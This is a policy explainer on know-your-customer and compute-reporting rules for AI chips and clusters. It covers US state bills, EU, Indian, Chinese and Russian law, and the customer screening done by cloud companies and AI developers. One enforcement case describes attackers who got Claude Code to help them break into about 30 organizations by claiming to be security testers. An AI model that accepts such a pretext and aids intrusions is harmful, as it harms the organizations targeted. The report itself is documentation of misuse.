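- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the service, with dates and times
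- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines training or running the customer's models

These checks covered American customers as well as foreign ones, unlike those in the 2024 cloud proposal. They were looser in other ways, since the bill did not require operators to identify beneficial owners. It explicitly required validation only for repeat customers, so a company that needed a single large run could have given a false name without facing a mandatory check. Operators could also accept a corporate contact in place of a named individual.

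The repeat check is hard to apply to a developer that rents a standing fleet, because it is unclear when one "utilization" ends and the next begins.

The bill's most unusual requirement for operators was that they be able to shut down a customer's work, but the section on operators did not specify when they should do so. The requirement covered models in use as well as models in training, so a shutdown could have cut off a hospital that relied on the customer's model. The bill required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure before shutting down their own models, but did not require the same of operators.

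An operator that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A $50,000 penalty is less than 0.05 percent of a $140 million contract. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order, which would have worried a large cloud company more than the fines.

### The veto

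In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their cost and the number of operations used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

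Newsom mentioned computing providers once, in describing the bill, and did not criticize their duties. His main objection still applies to those duties, because the operators' checks depended on the same thresholds. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied through his office that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

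### What later state laws left out

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which dropped the operator duties. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A cloud company has duties under it only if it is also a frontier developer. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, which partly addresses the complaint that compute thresholds ignore post-training.

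California's SB 53 requires large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents. None of them has to announce a training run before it starts, and no cloud company has to confirm how much computing a developer used. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them. A cloud provider's billing records would be one obvious way to check, but the law gives the state no special access to them.

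New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also regulates developers. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it uses the same thresholds as SB 53 but also requires each large developer to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator, and renew it every two years. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses and, if the company is privately held, everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. That ownership threshold is much stricter than the 25% in the 2024 cloud proposal.

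New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval. The department can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. A company that rents out chips but trains no model doesn't have to file, even if it rents out 100,000 of them.

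### Laws protecting a "right to compute"

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), by contrast, limits the power of state and local governments to restrict people's lawful use of computers. A restriction that infringes on rights to property or free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, meaning that no less restrictive measure could achieve that interest.

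A Montana license requirement for large clusters would be subject to this test, because the act's definition of government action includes permits. It is less clear whether the act covers identity checks. It applies only to measures that restrict the use of computers, and an operator that keeps a list of its customers can still rent to all of them. A rule that made operators turn away customers they could not identify would be easier to challenge. The act allows the state to deal with nuisances from data center buildings, such as noise, and it does not bind the federal government. A later legislature could amend the act because it is an ordinary statute.

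Few states have followed Montana's right-to-compute law so far. New Hampshire's version did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio bill was in a House committee in spring 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's page *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. *Right to compute explained*, a guide from the advocacy group State Policy Network, presents Montana's law as a broad principle of liberty combined with safeguards for high-consequence uses.

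### Could a state still pass operator duties?

A state could pass something like SB 1047's operator section today, because no federal statute overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the three main federal attempts to override them in the past year: an executive order, a White House framework for legislation, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission. The executive order, issued in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. The department joined a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled.

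Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for developers, with duties that vary by developer size. It would bar states from placing new obligations on "artificial intelligence developers" for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On a plain reading, a state could still require a cloud company to identify its customers. The bill's effect is less clear for a company such as Google, which both develops models and rents out chips.

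One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand, and Broadband Breakfast expects the question to go to a Democratic House in January. A state law aimed only at Chinese customers would also face the objection that foreign policy belongs to the federal government. SB 1047 avoided that objection by treating all customers alike.

### Registering or licensing the cluster itself

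SB 1047 would not have required operators to tell California that their clusters existed. A registry would require them to tell the government where their clusters are and who runs them. Licensing goes further by requiring operators to get permission before running the machines. Energy filings show the state how much power a site uses, but not what the machines are doing.

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a form of federal registration in April 2024. Under their framework, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would have had to vet their customers and report large purchases or uses to a new oversight body. The senators suggested using the threshold in Executive Order 14110. The framework would have required developers to get a license to release a frontier model, but not to run a cluster. A bill based on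 the framework followed in December and lapsed when that Congress ended.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign and policy group ControlAI, proposed that a national regulator license cloud companies and data centers with more than 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of the senators' figure. Operators would have to identify their customers and track their physical chips.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, sets the lowest threshold. Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and colleagues published it in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would require countries to place every cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to monitoring, and to ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s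 would need about five years to reach that limit, but 60 such clusters working together could reach it in a month, so exempting small clusters would make the ban easy to evade.

| Proposal | Clusters covered | What the operator files | Who approves the cluster | What follows a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senators' framework | About 101,000 H100s, in 16-bit arithmetic | Large purchases and uses of hardware | Nobody | Does not arise |
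| *A Narrow Path* | About 100 H100s | License application | National regulator | The operator may not run the cluster |
| Draft treaty | More than 16 H100s | Details of the cluster, through its government | Its government, under international monitoring | The cluster must close or move to a monitored site |

California's newest data center laws resemble energy regulation more than know-your-customer rules. Newsom signed seven of them on September 21, 2026. They require operators to disclose their water use, pay for electricity grid upgrades and undergo more environmental review (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*). The laws are meant to make the industry cover its own costs, according to LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026). Such rules need not distinguish a site that trains frontier models from one that streams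 films, since the two can have the same effect on the grid.

### The case for each

The argument for a registry is that it would help officials while placing little burden on anyone. Officials would know whom to call in an emergency, and they could compare the list with records of chip sales to find undeclared clusters. Operators wouldn't need approval, so a mistaken official couldn't block a legitimate project. But a dishonest operator could choose not to file, and a list of the country's largest clusters would be valuable to spies and saboteurs.

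Licensing lets the government require secure buildings, customer checks and a tested shutdown procedure before any training begins. An operator that could lose its whole business also has a much stronger reason to comply than one facing a $50,000 fine. Licensing matters most to people who think a single training run could cause irreversible harm, since a penalty afterward would be no use.

Skeptics will see licensing mostly as a source of delay and a way for officials to decide who may compete. They can also point out that the regulator would have to judge a cluster before knowing what its customers will train, and the same chips could train a weather model or a dangerous model. At ControlAI's threshold, many universities and small providers would need a license. The senators' threshold would exempt almost all of them, along with many clusters large enough to train a frontier model.

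Energy data has the advantage that the utility measures it independently of the operator. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a cluster at the senators' threshold would draw about 140 megawatts, which no utility could overlook. Officials would have good reason to ask what was inside a site that drew that much and had no registered cluster. The method fails at the lower thresholds because a hundred H100s draw about 140 kilowatts, which could pass for an ordinary office building's load, and the 16 in the draft treaty draw about 22 kilowatts.

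## What do other countries require?

India, China and Russia already require cloud companies to identify their customers. No general US federal rule does. All three governments wanted to trace hackers and fraudsters, and China and Russia also wanted to monitor what people do online. Their rules apply to a student renting one small server as much as to a company renting 10,000 AI chips. The European Union and South Korea have reporting rules written for AI, but these apply to companies that develop large models. No country is known to require a cloud company to report a customer's training run.

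| Rule | Who must act | What they collect or report | How long they keep it | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Notice that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP | 10 years for technical documents of non-EU developers | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU energy rules | Data-center operator | Owner, location, power and water use | Reports due every year | Governments; the public sees totals | Each country decides |
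| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developer | Risk management for models above 10^26 FLOP | No fixed period known | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order |
| India, 2022 directions | Data center, cloud or server provider | Seven items about each customer | Five years after the account closes | Cyber agency, on request | One year in prison and 10 million rupees |
| China, anti-fraud law | Cloud or hosting provider | Customer's real identity | At least six months for network logs | Regulators and police | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and loss of license |
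| Russia, hosting law | Hosting provider | Identity of every client | No fixed period known | Security service and internet regulator | Removal from the register of lawful hosts |

### Europe and South Korea ask the developer

About 3,250 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. *Article 52*, whose official text is on the European Commission's site, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it, and to include the information that proves this. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on its own initiative.

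The words about learning in advance mean that a developer planning to exceed the threshold has to notify the Commission at about the time training begins. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, so the Commission could hear of the run while it is still going on. If the duty began only once the threshold was passed, the company with 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could wait until day 44, because it would pass 10^25 operations on the thirtieth day of training. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers who break the rules.

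The European Commission said in its Q&A on the AI Act that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing at a cost of tens of millions of euros each. Epoch AI's projections for even larger models show that this description is out of date. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

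A developer's duty to notify the European Commission depends on where it offers its model. A company that trains in Texas and sells in Paris must notify the Commission, but one that trains in Frankfurt and sells only in Brazil does not have to. The Frankfurt data center has no duty to report the training run to anyone, wherever the model is sold.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is the closest equivalent. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce the risks and send the science ministry the results. The government promised at least a year without fines. As in Europe, these duties do not apply to the company that rents out the chips.

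### What European data centers already report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires every data center whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report its owner, operator, location, power use and water use each year. A cluster of fewer than 400 H100s can draw that much, so the directive covers smaller AI clusters than the American remote access rule. It also covers sites that only store email, since the threshold is based on power. The reports don't include which chips a site contains or who rents them.

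A separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires medium-sized and large cloud and data-center companies to register their addresses, contact details and IP address ranges. Officials could combine the two sets of data into a fairly good list of possible large AI clusters, but they would still have to ask each operator what it was running.

EU law does not require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. Since August 2026, prosecutors in one member state have been able to order a provider in another to hand over subscriber data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The provider can hand over only what it chose to collect.

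The Commission's 2026 proposal for a cloud law has other aims. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summarizes its main parts: faster permits for data centers in special zones, assessments of countries' dependence on foreign suppliers, and common rules for public purchasing. According to the Parliament, the Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-center capacity in five to seven years. That goal gives it some reason to avoid new paperwork for operators.

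### India's customer records

India has the rule that most resembles the identification half of the 2024 US cloud proposal. CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyberattacks, issued it in April 2022 because investigators often found that providers did not have the information they needed. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require data centers, cloud companies, providers of virtual private servers and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's internet address) to record:

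- the customer's validated name
- the dates of hire
- the internet addresses the customer receives or uses
- the email address, internet address and time at sign-up
- the purpose of hiring the service
- a validated address and contact numbers
- the customer's "ownership pattern"

Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves, however short the rental. The rules apply equally to Indian and foreign customers, whereas the American proposal would have required providers to verify only foreigners and to keep their records for two years.

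The directions also require almost every company in India to report cyberattacks within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days. They mention AI once, in the list of systems for which a company must report attacks. A provider must ask customers what they will use its service for, but "software development" seems to be an acceptable answer from a company training a frontier model, since CERT-In did not specify how detailed the answer must be or set a computing threshold.

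The term "validated" is equally loose. CERT-In listed passports, voter cards and other acceptable documents for cryptocurrency exchanges, which the same directions cover, but prescribed no method for cloud companies. It then narrowed the ownership requirement through its answers to common questions, reposted by TaxGuru as *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*. A provider need only record whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, a company or something else, with brief details of its key managers. Providers don't have to trace shareholders, so a file that meets this standard could omit a Chinese parent company.

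In the same answers, CERT-In softened other parts of the directions. It said it would request records case by case after an incident, through an official of at least deputy secretary rank, and would reserve penalties for deliberate violations. It exempted companies' internal VPNs. It also said providers could store logs abroad if they could produce them in reasonable time. However, the directions require storage "within the Indian jurisdiction", and the next answer repeats that requirement for anyone serving users in India. CERT-In added that its answers are not a legal document, so a provider that relies on the lenient ones takes some risk.

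### How the industry reacted, and what followed

The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* reports that a trade group representing Apple, Google and Microsoft objected to the directions. Critics thought the rules cumbersome and feared that the stored records would attract thieves. The directions were due to take effect on June 27, 2022. That day, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) left the content of the rules unchanged but gave small firms until September 25 to comply, and gave all providers until the same date to start validating names and addresses.

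Three large VPN companies, ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark, removed their servers from India but kept offering Indian internet addresses through "virtual" servers located elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *Top VPN becomes the latest to be hit*. CERT-In claims authority over foreign companies in cyber incidents, but it is hard to inspect a server in another country. The companies' exit shows little about AI computing, because a rule requiring names undermines the anonymity that VPN companies sell, whereas a company renting out thousands of chips already knows whom it is billing.

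A small Indian hosting company, SnTHostings, went to court instead. It called the directions an existential threat, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delhi HC issues notice in SnTHosting's challenge to legality of CERT-In's Directions*. On September 28, 2022, the Delhi High Court gave the government four weeks to reply (Inc42's *SnTHostings Sues Indian Govt, Challenges Legality Of VPN Rules*). No ruling is known.

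India raised the maximum fine a hundredfold on November 30, 2023, from 100,000 rupees to 10 million (a little over $100,000), according to an electronics ministry memo, MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023). The maximum prison term stayed at one year, even though the amending law removed prison terms from several other sections of the Information Technology Act. A 2026 law softened penalties in 79 acts, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the Information Technology Act among them.

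The directions were still in force in July 2026, when *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?* (Vatsa, 2026) described them alongside an April order telling VPN companies to block gambling sites. In November CERT-In issued guidelines for auditing the security of companies' AI systems. The guidelines repeat the six-hour and 180-day periods (Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, 2026), but they name no legal basis, start date or penalty, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). An audit of a company's own AI system would also not identify anyone renting its chips.

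### China: real names before service

China has required real names for internet access, phone lines and messaging accounts since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of December 2022 explicitly covers cloud services, server hosting and rented server space. A provider must obtain the customer's real identity when it signs the contract, and may not serve a customer who refuses. This is stricter than the American proposal, which would have allowed limited use while a check was under way.

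Companies that run networks in China must also assist the police and state security agencies. A foreign cloud company generally reaches Chinese customers through a local partner that holds the telecommunications license. For example, two Chinese companies operate Amazon's Chinese regions as a separate service. In practice the partner checks and stores customers' identities, so the American company may have no identity records of its own.

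China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Developers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. A company that trains a very large model for internal research has nothing to file under these rules. In January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law added a general commitment to monitor AI risks, without a computing threshold. The government has other ways to learn about large clusters, since it helps plan and finance many of them.

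### Russia: registered hosts and identified clients

Russia combines customer checks with a register of providers. Since February 1, 2024, a company must be on the public register kept by Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, to sell "processing power" for data permanently connected to the internet. Gorodissky's *Russia Introduced New Requirements for Hosting Providers* (2024), a law-firm guide, concludes that this wording covers cloud hosting and virtual servers but probably not colocation, where customers bring their own machines. If so, a developer that put its own chips in a rented hall would fall outside the rule.

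Registered hosts must identify all clients, cooperate with the Federal Security Service in surveillance and investigations, and block access to illegal material. Roskomnadzor removes hosts from the register if they ignore its instructions. The deterrent was weak at first. In February 2024 the law contained no fine for operating without registration, according to DataGuidance's *Roskomnadzor announces unregistered hosting providers are prohibited from offering hosting services*. Roskomnadzor could still block websites, and that April it restricted access to those of Amazon Web Services, GoDaddy and other foreign hosts, Interfax (2024) reported.

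The check can be quick. Clients can identify themselves with a Russian digital signature, company registration papers or a payment from a bank account in Russia or an allied customs union. One large host requires only a confirmed mobile number, as Rucenter's *Identification of hosting owners* explains. Russians need a passport to get a SIM card, so the security service can trace the number to a name, though not to whoever is behind a company. Gorodissky notes that foreign companies have to buy hosting through local representatives or intermediaries. This rule may make foreign customers harder to identify, since the account is in the intermediary's name.

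A Russian law signed on July 23, 2025 also requires the digital ministry to create and maintain a register of data centers, according to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *Принят закон, регулирующий деятельность дата-центров* (2025) ("Law regulating data centers adopted").

### Countries that host American chips

Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have thousands of advanced US chips, and none is known to have a general law requiring data centers to identify the companies that use them. Malaysia came closest in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The rule applies only to chips that leave the country, so an operator in Johor needs no permit to rent 5,000 chips to a company in Shenzhen if the chips stay in Malaysia.

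Singapore has relied on ordinary criminal law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the machines would end up. A charge like this requires that someone lied to a supplier, so it would not apply to a data center that rents openly to Chinese customers.

In the Gulf, these duties come mostly from agreements with the United States. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones. That November the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can be much more demanding than a statute because the seller can withhold the next shipment. However, they bind only the company that accepted them, so a smaller data center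 nearby has no such duties unless its own supplier needs a license.

### One customer under several laws

Suppose an American cloud company rents 4,000 H100s in Mumbai for 90 days to a startup in Bengaluru. The startup, whose parent is in Shenzhen, plans to sell its model in Europe. At 40% of peak speed, a training run using all the chips for the full 90 days would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

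India requires the cloud provider to validate the startup's name and address, record its managers and purpose, and keep the file for five years after the contract ends. The provider can do all of this without learning that the startup's parent is in Shenzhen. Under the US remote access rule, the location of the parent's headquarters is decisive, and 4,000 chips is more than five times the licensing threshold. A complete Indian file therefore doesn't prove that the provider may serve the customer. In every country, the provider needs to ask about customers' ultimate parents, even if local law doesn't require it.

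A provider operating in several countries can't simply apply the strictest rule on keeping and sharing records worldwide. EU privacy law allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it has a valid reason, and India's five-year minimum does not obviously justify keeping a German customer's file that long. EU law also limits what a provider may give foreign governments from data it holds in Europe. When companies asked CERT-In what to do with logs containing personal data protected by European law, it answered only that existing confidentiality duties had not changed. A cautious provider would collect similar information at sign-up everywhere but store each country's records separately, with its own deletion date and procedure for official requests.

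The startup must notify the European Commission itself, because it will sell the model in the EU. The cloud company's bill in Mumbai would show 8.64 million chip-hours, enough to check whether the startup's figure was plausible. Neither Indian nor European law requires the cloud company to send that bill to the Commission.

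## How do cloud companies and AI developers screen customers now?

Outside countries such as India and China, cloud companies mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check customers, beyond what sanctions and export controls require. The usual checks establish that a customer can pay, that its name is not on a sanctions list and, later, that its machines are not being used in attacks. Since 2025, AI developers that sell access to finished models have gone further, sometimes asking for a passport and a selfie. Neither kind of company routinely confirms who ultimately owns a customer or what the customer is doing.

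### Opening an account at a large cloud company

A new company in Toronto that wants to train a model on Amazon Web Services (AWS) enters a name, a postal address, an email address, a phone number and a payment card. AWS sends a code to the phone and places a small temporary charge on the card. The card gives some evidence of identity because the bank that issued it has checked the cardholder, but AWS does not see the bank's file, and a stolen card works until its owner notices.

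AWS also has to avoid customers under US sanctions. Cloud companies compare names and addresses with government lists. AWS addresses ownership through its customer agreement, which customers accept by clicking. In it, they promise that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on those lists.

Screening customers against a sanctions list can miss some who are sanctioned. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to settle charges that it had supplied software and services to sanctioned customers, many of them in Russia and Crimea. Its screening had missed unlisted companies owned by someone on the list, as well as names that customers typed in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. Some of the sales went through resellers that had not given Microsoft complete information about the final customer.

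The Toronto company has now passed every identity check but still can't rent an H100. A new AWS account usually starts with an allowance of zero for the machines that carry these chips, and the customer must request more. Google Cloud excludes AI chips from its free trial. These limits are meant to protect the companies from unpaid bills and from running out of chips, but they also keep a stranger from starting a large training run on the first day. That may make them the most useful check in the process for anyone worried about unknown developers.

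For a very large order, the sales team asks about budget, schedule and technical needs to close the deal and get paid. But an established customer can rent a lot of computing power without talking to anyone. AWS has let customers reserve up to 64 machines, or 512 H100s, for about six months through its website if they pay in advance. At 40% of peak speed, that comes to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, close to the estimate for training DeepSeek's V3. The 512 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 8.1 million, below the threshold of the 2026 remote access rule.

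The contract includes an acceptable-use policy, a list of things customers may not do. AWS's policy bans illegal activity, attacks on other computers, spam and material that exploits children. It does not ban training a very large model or require customers to disclose it. Google Cloud's terms require customers to get written approval for one kind of heavy computing, cryptocurrency mining, which is a common use of hijacked accounts. Cloud companies are evidently willing to ask how customers will use their services when some uses would cost the companies money.

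### Specialists, marketplaces and resellers

CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out chips, got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. A provider like that knows its main customers through lawyers, credit checks and long negotiations, so it would learn little about them from an identification rule.

Marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where owners of AI chips rent them to strangers, are at the other extreme. A customer can start with an email address and a few dollars, paid by card or in cryptocurrency. The owner of the machine sees a job running but doesn't learn whose it is, and the marketplace may have little more than the email address and a payment record. A law that places duties on "the provider" would have to define whether that is the machine's owner or the marketplace. Most of the machines are too poorly connected for frontier training, but they would work well for a hacker.

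Cloud companies' rules for resellers vary just as much. Microsoft requires its cloud resellers to set up a separate account for each client and to confirm that the client has accepted Microsoft's own agreement. This gives Microsoft at least a name for each client, though the reseller supplies it. A cloud company without such a rule may have only the reseller's name.

### What triggers a review, and what the provider may inspect

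Most reviews at a cloud company begin with a complaint from someone under attack, an automatic alert about unusual traffic, or a failed payment. AWS forwards complaints to the customer and may suspend the account if it gets no answer within 24 hours. Google Cloud gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation and can suspend them immediately in an emergency.

AWS promises not to look at customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law, so its investigators work mainly from account details, bills and network traffic.

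A company that sells access to its own model can inspect much more, because every request passes through its systems. To look for abuse, OpenAI has normally kept requests and answers from its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model) for up to 30 days, and Google has kept those from its Gemini API for 55 days. Customers with special agreements can be exempt. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes reviews prompted by the company's own detection systems and by reports from users.

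Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. Anthropic can suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer, or one of the customer's own users, is breaking the rules. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice of the suspension, but the notice need not come in advance, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. To end the contract over a breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. These protections do little for a startup whose product stopped working on the day of the suspension. Disputes go to arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin after up to 45 days of informal talks.

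### Three cases of enforcement

In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, investigated again and in September disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's storage and AI services. It said it had reviewed its own business records, including bills and staff messages, but not the customer's files, and that those records supported parts of the reporting.

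Microsoft already knew who this customer was, so a better identity check would have changed nothing. Before the journalists called, it also had the records that supported the decision, but it needed a reason to review them with a specific suspicion in mind.

In another Microsoft case, the company found in 2024 that a group was using stolen API keys, the passwords that software uses to log in, to generate harmful images with OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. Every request came from a legitimate company's account, but the pattern of use did not fit the account holders, which exposed the theft. The group also sold access to others. Microsoft sued, seized a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 named four suspects, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

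In the third case, the users lied about their purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it found that a group, which it judged to be backed by the Chinese state, was using the accounts to try to break into about 30 organizations. The users had told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defenses. Anthropic closed the accounts as it identified them and warned the targets, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

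### Where the developers sell, and to whom

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of countries where they offer their models, and none of the lists includes mainland China or Russia. Developers enforce these lists mainly by checking customers' IP addresses, phone numbers and payment details, but RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs. OpenAI's list was easier to ignore before July 2024, when the company began blocking API traffic from unsupported places.

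| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland China and Russia | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Identity documents | Government ID to verify an organization for some advanced models | Government photo ID and sometimes a selfie, for selected accounts | No general requirement known |
| Majority-ownership test | None known | More than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions | None known |
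| Using the model to train competitors | Banned | Banned without approval | Banned |

OpenAI introduced its organization check in April 2025. Someone at the organization shows a government ID from a supported country. The same ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, which slows attempts to open many accounts with it. The check ties a person to the account but doesn't cover whether someone else owns that person's employer.

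### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It barred any organization whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The Decoder called the change the first of its kind by a major US AI company.

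The rule covers more than majority ownership, which is only one example of control. The Singapore company from the earlier discussion of export licenses has a 45% Chinese shareholder and no parent, so it passes the 50% test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the shareholder in fact runs the company. A startup wholly owned by one person living in Shanghai is not owned by a *company* from an unsupported region, so only the general wording about control would exclude it.

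Indirect ownership can be measured in two ways. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 80% of a startup in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 48% of the startup, just under the limit. But following majority stakes down the chain puts the startup over the limit, because the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the startup. Anthropic did not specify a method, although the word "control" favors the second.

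Anthropic also did not explain how it would find out who owns a customer. Sign-up details and internet addresses do not show this. Some countries' company registers are closed to the public, and even public ones may name only the first owner in a chain. Anthropic can ask the customer, and a lie would give it grounds to close the account, but a plausible answer from a front company would probably pass. The rule is most effective against well-known companies whose ownership anyone can look up, which also have the most to lose if they are caught lying.

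### What a passport can establish

Anthropic began checking some customers' identity documents in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these customers must show a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and sometimes take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital licenses do not count. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them when needed, such as during an appeal.

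Anthropic's ID checks apply only to some users. In June, a spokesperson said they were for a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and were meant to let those users appeal, as SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports. By November, the known triggers included access from an unsupported region and unauthorized resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Under a policy that took effect on November 12, eligibility depends on where a user is and who controls the user's company.

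A passport shows a customer's citizenship but not where they live. A Chinese citizen, for example, may live in Toronto. Users' experiences suggest that this causes trouble. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October, several people said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they showed Russian documents. One of those complaining was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Some Chinese passport holders said they kept their access, while one reported passing a review on October 31 and losing the account after a second review on November 12.

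These complaints come from the internet, and people who pass a check without trouble rarely post about it. An account may also have had other problems, such as logins from Russia. But a utility bill, a residence permit or months of login records would give a developer better evidence of where someone lives.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Claude封号简史* ("A brief history of Claude bans") (袁, 2026). Most of the 11.4 million accounts cannot have belonged to separate offenders, since one operator can open thousands.

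Banned users can log in to appeal, and holders of consumer accounts can still export their data. 袁 reports that users submitted 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and that Anthropic reversed the ban in 42,000 cases, or nearly 11%. In the second half of 2025, it reversed 1,700 of 52,000, or about 3%. The increase could mean that the new systems made more mistakes, or that reviewers became more willing to correct them. Neither percentage is an error rate for all bans, because only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal in 2026. Fraudsters with spare accounts and honest users who switch to a competitor have little reason to appeal.

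袁 describes a user in China who took precautions against being banned for their location, at first writing to Claude only in English. After more than a year, Anthropic closed the account because its systems had classified the user as under 18.

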